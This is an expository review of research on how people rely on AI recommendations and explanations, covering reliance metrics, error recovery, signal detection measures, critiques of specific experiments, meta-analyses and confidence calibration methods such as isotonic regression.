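# Fitting AI explanations to the case and the user so that people can tell when a model is likely to be wrong

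## Background: AI advice, explanations and reliance

In AI-advised decision making, an AI system recommends an answer for one case, and a person decides whether to take it and is responsible for the result. Doctors get such advice on which patients are likely to be readmitted to hospital, and judges on how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three rival views of good reliance, all of which leave the person in control of the final decision.

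Many of these systems also display an explanation, which can be anything on the screen, besides the recommendation, that bears on why the recommendation may be right or wrong, such as coloured words, a similar past case, a paragraph of reasons or a percentage. Explanations are also used for other purposes, such as debugging a model or auditing it for a regulator. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation can serve those purposes well and still do little to help someone make a single decision.

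In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) built a simple interface for AI advice. Participants read book reviews and clicked a button to label each one positive or negative. An AI called Marvin appeared over the button it recommended, with its confidence (the model's own estimate of the probability that it was right) underneath. For one review, Marvin wrongly recommended "positive" with 62.7% confidence. The interface highlighted the most positive sentence in the colour of the positive button. Because 62.7% counted as low, it also highlighted the most negative sentence as a counter-argument. The positive sentence gave participants a reason to agree with Marvin, but those who also read the negative one had a reason to go back to the full review.

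### Four outcomes

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Following Marvin's bad advice and clicking "positive" is over-reliance. A user who ignores Marvin avoids this mistake but loses the benefit of Marvin's good recommendations. Appropriate reliance means accepting recommendations when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong.

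When a decision has only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. Most decisions have more options, so a person who rejects a wrong answer still has to find a better one. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10% of the time and whose explanations let them tell perfectly when it is right. Avery, who scores 80% alone, reaches 82% with the AI. Blake, who scores 50% alone, reaches 55%. Both rely on the AI equally well, but Avery scores much higher because Avery is better at finding the right answer when the AI is wrong.

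Researchers also report team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right when a person decides with the AI's advice. The ambitious target is complementary performance, which means that the team is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone scored 51.1%, people with the AI's help 74.6%, and the AI by itself 87.0%. The AI's help improved people's accuracy, but this wasn't complementary performance because the AI alone was more accurate than the team. Bansal and colleagues found this pattern throughout the earlier studies they tabulated.

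Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by outcomes. Suppose two loan applications are identical on paper and the AI recommends the same thing for both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the definition in the table, following the AI was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the cases apart. They would instead call reliance appropriate when the user accepts advice from an AI that is *expected* to do better than the user would. Someone who is right 60% of the time should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even when it errs. The objection is hard to answer for a single decision, but over many decisions the four counts still show whether a display helps people separate good advice from bad or just makes them accept more of it. Applying Fok and Weld's definition also requires an estimate of who is more likely to be right,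 which users tend to lack.

A questionnaire about trust cannot measure any of this, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

### Origins in the study of automation

People worried about relying on machines too much or too little before there were machine-learning explanations. Engineers and psychologists who studied autopilots and factory controllers called these failures misuse and disuse. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take manual control as it crashed an Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost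 much of the benefit.

Lee and See's advice to designers was "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They also saw that trust can match a machine's ability on average and still be of little use. If an aid is right 84% of the time and its user trusts it equally in every case, the user can't tell which 16% of cases it is getting wrong. Trust is more useful when it rises and falls with the machine's ability from one situation to the next, so Lee and See urged designers to show operators how past performance had depended on circumstances.

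In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) showed students slides of terrain and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with an automated aid to advise them. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance "even when the trust was unwarranted", so it reduced under-reliance by making people more willing to accept the aid's advice in general.

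In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence. This second group had significantly fewer ice-related stalls, was more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working, and judged the system's accuracy more precisely.

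*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reported an earlier icing experiment with 27 pilots. Accurate advice improved their flying, but inaccurate advice made them do worse than pilots with no aid, especially when the display gave commands instead of reporting the situation.

### Kinds of explanation

Highlighted input features are the most common kind of explanation in the experiments. Software scores each part of the input by its influence on the model's output and marks the highest-scoring parts, such as words in a review, regions in an X-ray or columns in a loan application. For complex models, the scores are usually approximations that a separate method computes afterwards. Users tend to read too much into the highlights. *Explanation Navigator*, a 2026 paper on such misreadings, cites studies in which people took an explanation of one case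 as a rule about the whole model, and work in which people drew conclusions that the highlights did not support.

Another approach is to show similar past cases with their known answers. For Marvin's review, these would be similar reviews with their correct labels. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared showing examples with highlighting features. People who saw examples were more willing to switch from their own wrong answer to a right recommendation. They were also less likely than people with no explanation to keep their own right answer when the recommendation was wrong. The estimates are imprecise (the second difference could be anywhere from 1.0% to 24.6%), but both suggest that examples make people more likely to follow the AI.

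A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the recommendation. In Marvin's case, the explanation might be that the model would have classified the review as negative if the opening sentence had been less enthusiastic. This gives the user a sense of how close the decision was and what it depended on.

Written reasons have become the usual kind of explanation since language models became able to produce them on demand. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, distinguish several forms. A reasoning trace is the text a model generates before its answer, though companies often show users a summary instead. A model can also write an argument after answering, either a one-sided argument that supports only the recommended answer or a two-sided one that also gives the case against it. Marvin's pair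 of highlights was two-sided in this sense.

Sources are passages or documents that the user can consult. In Fok and Weld's example, the question is where Albert Einstein was born, and a passage from a trusted source containing the words "born in Ulm" answers it. Marvin could not provide such a source, because no outside document establishes whether a review is favourable.

Confidence figures are the simplest kind of explanation, though many papers don't count them as explanations. Bansal and colleagues used Marvin's confidence percentage as the baseline for judging explanations. The usefulness of these figures depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If the model is well calibrated, about 63 in 100 recommendations made at 62.7% confidence are right. Even then, the figure doesn't warn people of high-confidence errors.

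### Explaining the model and supporting the answer

Some of these explanations describe how the model reached its answer, while others give grounds for thinking the answer is right, and a user can easily confuse the two. Marvin's highlights were of both kinds. In one version of the interface, a method called LIME estimated which words had moved the model towards its answer. In the version with the 62.7% review, one of the researchers had picked the sentences by hand as the most convincing evidence for each label, so they contained no information about how the model worked. The two versions looked much alike on the screen, apart from the length of the highlighted text.

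An explanation can be faithful, meaning that it accurately represents how the model reached its answer, without helping the user check that answer. Fok and Weld describe a film review that opens with praise for the special effects and ends in disappointment. An AI calls the review positive and highlights the praise. Even if the highlights accurately show what influenced the model, the user still has to read to the end to find out that the reviewer disliked the film. Conversely, an explanation unrelated to how the model found its answer may let the user confirm the answer in seconds. Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, what matters is whether the user can verify the recommendation.

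Written reasons make the distinction hardest to see because they read like someone thinking aloud. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which a model's stated reasoning did not represent the process behind its output. They worry that steps resembling human deliberation invite people to defer. Even a trustworthy record of the reasoning would only partly help someone decide whether to accept an answer, because accurately reported steps can look sensible and still lead to a wrong conclusion.

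### The hope, and what an explanation can be fitted to

The hope behind showing explanations is that when the model is wrong, its explanation will look wrong too, so the user will rely on their own judgement in those cases and accept the model's advice in the rest. This is sometimes plausible. If the explanation for a lung-cancer diagnosis highlights a mark on the scan outside the lung, a radiologist has good reason to be suspicious. But the mistake has to be visible in the explanation, the user has to notice it, and the user then has to do better alone. Marvin's positive sentence did not meet the first condition, because it really was positive and there was nothing in it to object to.

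Explanations may not help people reject wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice based on several kinds of input, with or without explanations in ordinary language. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. Overall appropriate reliance still rose by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice, so the gain must have come from people accepting more of the correct advice. If the AI is right more often than it is wrong, making people more likely to accept its advice in general will raise the overall figure, even if they get no better at spotting errors.

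An adaptive explanation is an attempt to do better by changing the explanation's form, or whether it appears at all, according to a stated rule that responds to some part of the context. Highlighting different words in each review doesn't make an explanation adaptive, since every explanation of a single case varies with the case.

The choice of explanation depends on the case, the task and the user. A review that turns negative only in its last line may call for a different display from one that is negative throughout. Bansal and colleagues used highlights for reviews but written reasons for law-school admission questions, because highlighting words in a passage can't show that two claims contradict each other. Palod and colleagues found that reasoning traces or their summaries seemed to help most when people were familiar with a problem, while two-sided arguments seemed to help most when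 people doubted they could solve it.

The same user's trust in the AI can also change from moment to moment. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) starts from the idea that an explanation supporting the AI's advice helps most when trust is low and the user might dismiss sound advice. It hypothesizes that showing such explanations only at those moments will work better than showing them every time.

Bansal and colleagues used another part of the context, the model's confidence, when they had Marvin add a counter-argument to its less certain recommendations. Confidence is easy to use because most models can produce a figure without anyone having to study the user. But the rule adds no counter-argument when the model is confident and wrong. If Marvin had called the same review positive at 95% confidence, the rule would have left the negative sentence unmarked.

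## Measuring whether users reject the right outputs

An adaptive explanation is worth building only if people decide better with it, and to find that out researchers have to look at right and wrong recommendations separately. Let a be the AI's accuracy, p the share of its right recommendations that users accept, and r the error recovery rate, meaning the share of cases with a wrong recommendation in which the user still reaches the right answer. Team accuracy, T, is then

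T = a·p + (1 − a)·r

If each case has a single right answer, a user can reach it only by accepting a right recommendation, which happens in a·p of all cases, or by replacing a wrong recommendation with the right answer, which happens in (1 − a)·r of all cases.

### When a team beats its AI

Someone who accepts every recommendation scores exactly a. Rejecting a right recommendation loses a point that the AI would have scored, and these losses come to a·(1 − p). Recovered errors bring in (1 − a)·r. The team beats the AI alone only if it gains more than it loses, which rearranges to

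r / (1 − p) > a / (1 − a)

The left side is the rate at which the user fixes errors divided by the rate at which they throw away good advice, and the right side is the odds that the AI is right.

For an AI that is right 60% of the time, the odds of being right are 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. A user who rejects 10% of its right recommendations must therefore recover more than 15% of its errors to be more accurate than the AI. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the odds are 19, so the same user would have to recover more than 190% of the errors, which is impossible. A user who rejects only 2% of the right recommendations would still have to recover more than 38% of the errors, and one who rejects more than about 5.3% cannot be more accurate than the AI.

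So as models improve, an explanation that makes people warier in general does more harm than good, because the doubt it raises has to fall almost entirely on the few wrong answers to be useful. The possible gain also shrinks, since correcting every error could add 40 points to the 60% model but only 5 to the 95% model. The errors that remain in a better model may well be the ones that people find hardest to spot, which would lower r as the required ratio rises.

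The formula counts all mistakes equally, although some are worse than others. A hospital might accept a few unnecessary biopsies to find one more tumour, even if T fell. Where the law requires a person to decide, it may matter more whether the advice improves on that person's unaided decisions than whether the person with advice beats the AI alone.

### Puzzles and law-school questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which science and engineering students earned money for each correct answer. In the first two, the students solved visual puzzles by picking which of eight candidate panels was missing from a grid of shapes.

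In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of that answer. The explanation was either a few lines of reasons written by a language model or a heatmap of the image regions that had most affected a model's output. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after students saw the AI's answer, then fell slightly to 48.8% after they saw the explanation. The explanation made students more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66 alone, 3.61 after the AI's answer, and 3.81 after the explanation.

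It didn't help with the AI's errors in particular, either. When the AI was wrong, 33.7% of the students' answers were right both before and after they saw the explanation. With only 27 people, this experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

In the second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students ten hard puzzles each, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. They split the students into five groups of 20. One group worked without AI, and the other four saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with written reasons, a heatmap, or the model's probability for each of the eight candidates. The group without AI got 24.6% right, while the groups with AI got 53.5% to 60.5%. None of the explanations made students significantly more accurate than the answer by itself.

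The groups may still have reached their results in different ways. Students recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's errors when they saw written reasons, compared with 37.5% when they saw probabilities. The difference across the four groups was just short of statistical significance (p = .055), so it may be due to chance, but a result that close in groups of 20 is hardly evidence that the displays were equivalent. A more serious problem is that the written reasons came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from DCNet, a network trained on puzzles of this kind, and the researchers picked ten puzzles separately for each display. The students with written reasons may therefore have faced errors that were harder to catch.

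In the third experiment, 80 students answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, which asks readers to analyse short arguments. The AI, ChatGPT-5, was again right on six questions and wrong on four. This time the written reasons did very well. The table gives the results for both tasks, with the ratio r/(1 − p), which must exceed 1.5 for the team to beat an AI that is right 60% of the time.

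| Task and display | p | r | r/(1 − p) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, model's reasons | 84.2% | 16.2% | 1.03 | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 1.55 | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 0.73 | 48.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 0.78 | 47.0% |
| LSAT, expert's reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 1.14 | 55.5% |
| LSAT, model's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 4.40 | 72.5% |

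On the LSAT questions, students who saw the model's reasons accepted more of its right answers and recovered from more of its wrong ones. They were also significantly more accurate than students who saw any of the other displays. The paper reports the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy, so one of the two is probably a mistake, and the evidence on recovery alone is less secure. Even with this display, students failed to correct more than half of the model's errors.

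Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasons did so much better here because they suit a verbal task, while someone solving a puzzle has to translate them back into shapes. They also point out that the model, the quality of the explanations and the spread of the probabilities changed along with the task. On the LSAT, for instance, the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which would make its probabilities a poor guide.

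Another possibility, which the experiments cannot rule out, is that the difference between their prompts alone accounts for a good part of the contrast. For the puzzles, they asked the model to explain the best choice, so the reasons were one-sided. For the LSAT, they asked for a sentence or two on each of the four choices and showed the output unedited, so the reasons also discussed the alternatives.

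The 72.5% also doesn't establish complementary performance, which requires a team to beat both the person alone and the AI alone, because no group answered the LSAT questions unaided. And the AI scored 60% only because the researchers chose questions to produce that score. With p at 89.2% and r at 47.5%, a team would beat an AI only if the AI's accuracy were below about 81%. With a 95% accurate model, the same behaviour would give a team accuracy of 87.1%, about eight points below the model's own. People would presumably accept more answers from a model they knew to be that good, but to beat it they would have to accept very nearly all of its correct ones.

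Cohen and colleagues also tried a rule on the puzzle data. The rule used the AI's answer if the model's most probable answer led the runner-up by more than 10 percentage points, and the student's answer otherwise. It would have kept 95.0% of the right recommendations and recovered 31.2% of the errors, for an accuracy of 69.5%. That is nine percentage points higher than the same students achieved when they saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. This is only a recalculation of one group's answers, but it suggests that the students didn't make good use of the information in the probabilities.

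### Accepting more and discriminating better

Team accuracy can rise because people get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, or merely because they accept more recommendations of both kinds. Signal detection theory measures these two changes separately.

Write q for the share of *wrong* recommendations that users accept. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well users discriminate, and the criterion, c, measures how readily they accept:

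d′ = z(p) − z(q)

c = −½ [z(p) + z(q)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. d′ is zero if users accept right and wrong recommendations equally often. A negative c means users lean towards accepting.

Suppose people judge whether hotel reviews are real or fake. With only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation is right, so r = 1 − q. The invented figures below compare recommendations given alone, with persuasive reasons, and with evidence that people can check.

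| Display | p | q | d′ | c | T if AI is 80% right | T if AI is 50% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 70% | 40% | 0.8 | −0.1 | 68.0% | 65.0% |
| Persuasive reasons | 90% | 69% | 0.8 | −0.9 | 78.2% | 60.5% |
| Checkable evidence | 80% | 25% | 1.5 | −0.1 | 79.0% | 77.5% |

When an AI is right 80% of the time, persuasive reasons and checkable evidence each raise people's accuracy by about ten points. But the persuasive reasons do not change d′. They make people accept more recommendations, both right and wrong, and accuracy rises because most of the recommendations are right. When the AI is right only half the time, the same reasons make people less accurate than they were with the recommendation alone, while checkable evidence still helps.

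Users who are too suspicious of an AI benefit from accepting more of its outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes reflexive suspicion as a criterion that is too strict for the stakes, and over-reliance as one that is too lenient. But suspicious users could get the same benefit from a sentence telling them that the AI is usually right. If users accept everything, the team is exactly as accurate as the AI.

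*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos, with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. When the AI disagreed with someone and was right, that person switched to its answer 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person was right, the person switched 20% of the time. People could therefore tell right advice from wrong to a small extent, but they mostly kept their first answer. An earlier experiment, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020), also found that users could tell to some extent when the AI was wrong. Explanations did not significantly change this.

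Berger and colleagues used the same data to simulate an arrangement in which nobody has to judge advice. A person and the AI answer independently, and a second person, who has seen neither answer, settles any disagreement. This was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and it beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all of them on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were barely better than chance. The arrangement needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It would be a reasonable baseline for new kinds of explanation.

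### Counting changes of mind

Neither p nor r shows whether the advice made any difference. Suppose a user is right 80% of the time without ever looking at the AI's advice, and their mistakes are independent of the AI's. They will appear to rely on the AI skilfully, accepting 80% of its right recommendations and recovering from 80% of its errors.

To deal with this, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people to answer before they see the recommendation and again afterwards. They then set aside every case in which the first answer matched the AI's, since nobody can tell whether a user who already agreed was relying on it. The remaining cases give two measures:

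- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the user was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the user switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the user was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the user kept the right answer.

AI reliance and self-reliance both run from 0 to 1. The user who never looks at the AI would score 0 on AI reliance and 1 on self-reliance, which describes this user's behavior much better.

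Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's recommendation, and the other half also saw the words that had influenced it, highlighted according to their estimated effect. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers sampled the reviews so that it was right on half of them. Highlights raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline result (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a change that chance could easily explain. The researchers concluded that highlights had reduced under-reliance without simply making people follow the AI more.

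They also took the 71.9% as a sign that people without highlights were good at resisting wrong advice, which seems too generous. If people kept their own answer in 71.9% of the cases where the AI was wrong, they switched in 28.1% of them. They switched in 29.6% of the cases where it was right, so they changed their answers at nearly the same rate whether the advice was right or wrong. With highlights, people switched in 30.6% of the cases where the AI was wrong and 38.9% of those where it was right, so they may have been slightly better at telling good advice from bad. This was not enough for complementary performance, because team accuracy with highlights was 56.3%, not significantly different from what people achieved alone.

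People who give their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation may then defend that answer. In Cohen and colleagues' first experiment, students who were least confident in their initial answer adopted a conflicting recommendation 81.8% of the time, while the most confident did so only 35.9% of the time. Many real systems show the recommendation straight away, so findings about how often people change their answers may not apply to them.

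The three rival views of good reliance that Raees and Papangelis found use different measures. Of the 22 experiments in their review, ten judged reliance by the final decision alone, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two measured whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the user. Two papers could therefore report different rates of over-reliance from the same data. For example, if a user and the AI both start out wrong and the user keeps their answer, judging by the final decision counts this as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues' approach leaves the case out.

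### What the pooled evidence adds

Meta-analyses combine many experiments by converting each result to a common scale, usually the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. On this scale, 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest of these reviews for older systems, covering 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Neither explanations nor displays of confidence made a significant difference.

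One group of experiments they discuss used the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for three tasks, two of which had opposite results. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, so the AI would have done better by itself. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues guess that people who know the task better are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. In terms of the formula, there may also be a simpler reason, which is that r starts higher because people who are good at identifying birds are more likely to already know the right answer when the AI is wrong.

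The same team has since built a meta-analysis, restricted to generative AI, that AI agents update automatically. Its October 2026 run, described in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covered 420 papers and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53), but in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. But this compares different experiments, and the systems that gave explanations may have differed in other ways. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI's answer.

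The right way to test whether explanations help is to compare people who see a recommendation with an explanation to people who see the recommendation alone. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found only nine suitable articles for *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. People did much better with explained recommendations than with no help (an effect size of 0.59), but adding explanations to recommendations improved results by just 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30.

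*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) included three times as many articles, with 7,706 participants in this comparison. The added benefit was 0.09 standard deviations, which was now statistically significant. If people's scores typically vary by 15 percentage points, this is a gain of a little over one point. The benefit was larger in the experiments with the weakest methods (0.28) and not significant in those with the soundest (0.05). It did not differ significantly between highlighted features, examples and counterfactuals.

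On average, adding an explanation to a recommendation has very little effect. This could be because explanations never matter or because they help in some settings and harm in others. Schemmer and colleagues' 2022 figures suggest that the effect varies, since they estimated that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. Adaptive explanations could therefore do better than fixed ones, provided that someone can work out in advance where explanations help and where they harm. Haag's finding suggests that the type of explanation alone isn't enough to predict this. All these figures measure accuracy, so they can't show whether users got better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones or just accepted more of them.

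### Designing a fair test

A new explanation should be tested against the model's confidence figure, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, because that figure is easy to show and may be enough on its own. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that people may do better with a model whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones well than with a more accurate model whose confidence separates them badly. Improving on a recommendation shown alone is much easier. Haag's meta-analysis had to combine the two baselines, so even the small benefit it found is hard to interpret.

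The person and the AI should also be close enough in accuracy that each can contribute. Students working alone solved 24.6% of Cohen and colleagues' puzzles, so many who suspected an error would have had no better answer. A low recovery rate there might reflect poor puzzle-solving more than a poor explanation. Researchers could separate the two by recording how often people reject wrong recommendations as well as how often they replace them with the right answer, or by recruiting people who know the task. The participants were laypeople in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

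Errors should come from a real model. Seven of those 22 experiments simulated the AI, and an error that a researcher invents may be easier or harder to notice than one a model makes. Cohen and colleagues left the models' outputs unaltered but chose items so that 40% of the outputs were wrong. This is a sensible compromise, because at a natural error rate of 5% each participant would need 80 cases to see four errors. But people who see many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work. Reporting p and r separately lets readers substitute the accuracy of their own system, though p and r might change with it.

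Sample size is the weakest point of many of these experiments, because only the *wrong* recommendations that people see count towards it. If twenty people see four each, the sample is 80. If all 80 responses were independent, an observed recovery rate of 37.5% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. But a careful person tends to be careful every time, so the responses are not independent. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between one person's responses, the margin grows to about 15 points.

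A researcher would need roughly 350 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recovery from 30% to 40%. At four per person, that is about 90 people per group if the trials are independent and about 170 with the same moderate correlation. Cohen and colleagues had 20 per group and ran no power analysis beforehand. Adding people also cannot make up for using too few different errors. If everyone sees the same four wrong answers, the experiment measures how detectable those four are, and other wrong answers might be much easier or harder to detect.

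Signal detection measures are also hard to calculate from small numbers, because someone who sees only four errors will often accept all or none of them, and z is infinite at 0% and 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends the usual correction of adding half to the count and one to the total, so that none out of four becomes 0.5 out of 5, or 10%. It also recommends estimating sensitivity over several sets of items.

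Finally, researchers should record what people do, not only how they rate the display. Students rated the written reasons for the puzzles 4.10 out of 5 for understanding and the probabilities 4.21, but they recovered less than half as many errors with the written reasons. On the LSAT questions, the display with the best ratings also produced the best decisions. Ratings can't show that a display worked, though they may help researchers find out why one failed.

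### Language models as participants

Large experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have asked whether language models could take their place. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) had 14 models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, go through adapted versions of five published studies of explanations. They checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had, not whether their scores matched, using a correlation that is 1 for an identical order and −1 for a reversed one. The correlation averaged 0.65 across the five studies and was positive overall for every model.

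One of the five studies measured reliance in two tasks, predicting people's incomes from census data and predicting occupations from short biographies. In the income task, all 14 models' rankings correlated positively with the human ranking, with an average correlation of 0.67. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because there were only three conditions to rank, and three items in random order have an even chance of scoring 0.5 or better. For six of the models, the uncertainty range extended below zero. The three conditions were no AI advice, advice with highlights and advice with similar examples. None gave advice without an explanation, so we can't tell from the ranking what either explanation added to the advice alone.

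The biographies task had a more basic problem. The models did so well unaided that advice could do little to improve their scores, and Kenny and colleagues left the task out of their main results. A stand-in that can already solve the task won't be misled where a person would be, and the error recovery rate is meant to detect when people are misled. This problem is likely to grow as models improve. Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to screen candidate explanations, starting with about 100 runs per condition, and then testing the promising ones on people.

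## Changing the explanation when the model is unsure

Models are usually wrong more often when their confidence is low, so the simplest adaptive explanation changes when confidence falls below a threshold. To build one, a designer has to get a confidence score for each recommendation, adjust the scores until they match how often the model is right, choose a threshold, and decide what users should see above and below it.

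### Getting and calibrating a confidence score

A neural network that sorts inputs into categories calculates a number for each category. A function called softmax turns these numbers into positive values that add up to 1, and the largest value usually serves as the confidence in the recommended answer. These values look like probabilities, but the calculation doesn't ensure that recommendations with a value of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Getting a confidence figure from a language model that writes free text is harder.

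Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a 5-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one on pictures from 100 categories. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. The likely cause is training, which rewards a network for giving the right answer a high probability. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can improve its training score only by becoming more confident. On new images it is just as confident but right less often.

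To measure the mismatch, researchers sort recommendations into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of recommendations in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model makes half its recommendations with about 70% confidence, and 65% of them are right. It makes the other half with about 95% confidence, and 85% of those are right. The gaps are 5 and 10 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 7.5 points.

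To correct the scores, a developer uses cases with known answers to fit a function that converts raw confidence to calibrated confidence. The *Probability calibration* guide for the Python library scikit-learn explains that these should be cases the model did not see in training, because models do better on their training data than on new data. A function fitted to the training data would therefore produce probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

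The network behind Marvin was poorly calibrated, and Bansal and colleagues corrected it with isotonic regression. This method assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower chance of being right. Let x be a case's raw score and y be 1 if the recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong. The method chooses calibrated values, g, that minimize the sum of (y − g)² while ensuring that g never falls as x rises.

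Here is an invented example with eight held-out recommendations:

| Raw confidence | Was it right? | Calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | No | 0% |
| 62% | Yes | 50% |
| 70% | No | 50% |
| 78% | Yes | 67% |
| 84% | Yes | 67% |
| 90% | No | 67% |
| 95% | Yes | 100% |
| 99% | Yes | 100% |

The algorithm starts by giving each case a value of 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, then looks for places where the value drops as the raw score rises. The value drops between 62% (right) and 70% (wrong), so the algorithm merges those two cases and gives both their average, 50%. It also drops between 84% and 90%. Merging those two gives 50%, which is lower than the value of 1 at 78%, so the algorithm merges all three cases, which average 67%, and no drops remain. If the model later makes a recommendation with a raw score of 90%, the system will display 67%.

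Each merged block takes the average of its own cases, so the calibrated scores match the data used for fitting perfectly, as *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves. They may not match new cases. The 100% at the top of the table, for example, comes from only two recommendations, which is too few to trust. scikit-learn's advice is to choose isotonic regression over a simpler method only when there are more than about 1,000 cases. One simpler method is temperature scaling, which divides all the network's numbers by one constant before softmax. Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective on most of their datasets.

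Calibration makes confidence scores match accuracy on average, but it does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, so it can't move a wrong answer with a raw score of 99% below a right answer with a raw score of 90%. A model that gave every recommendation the same confidence could be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help people find errors.

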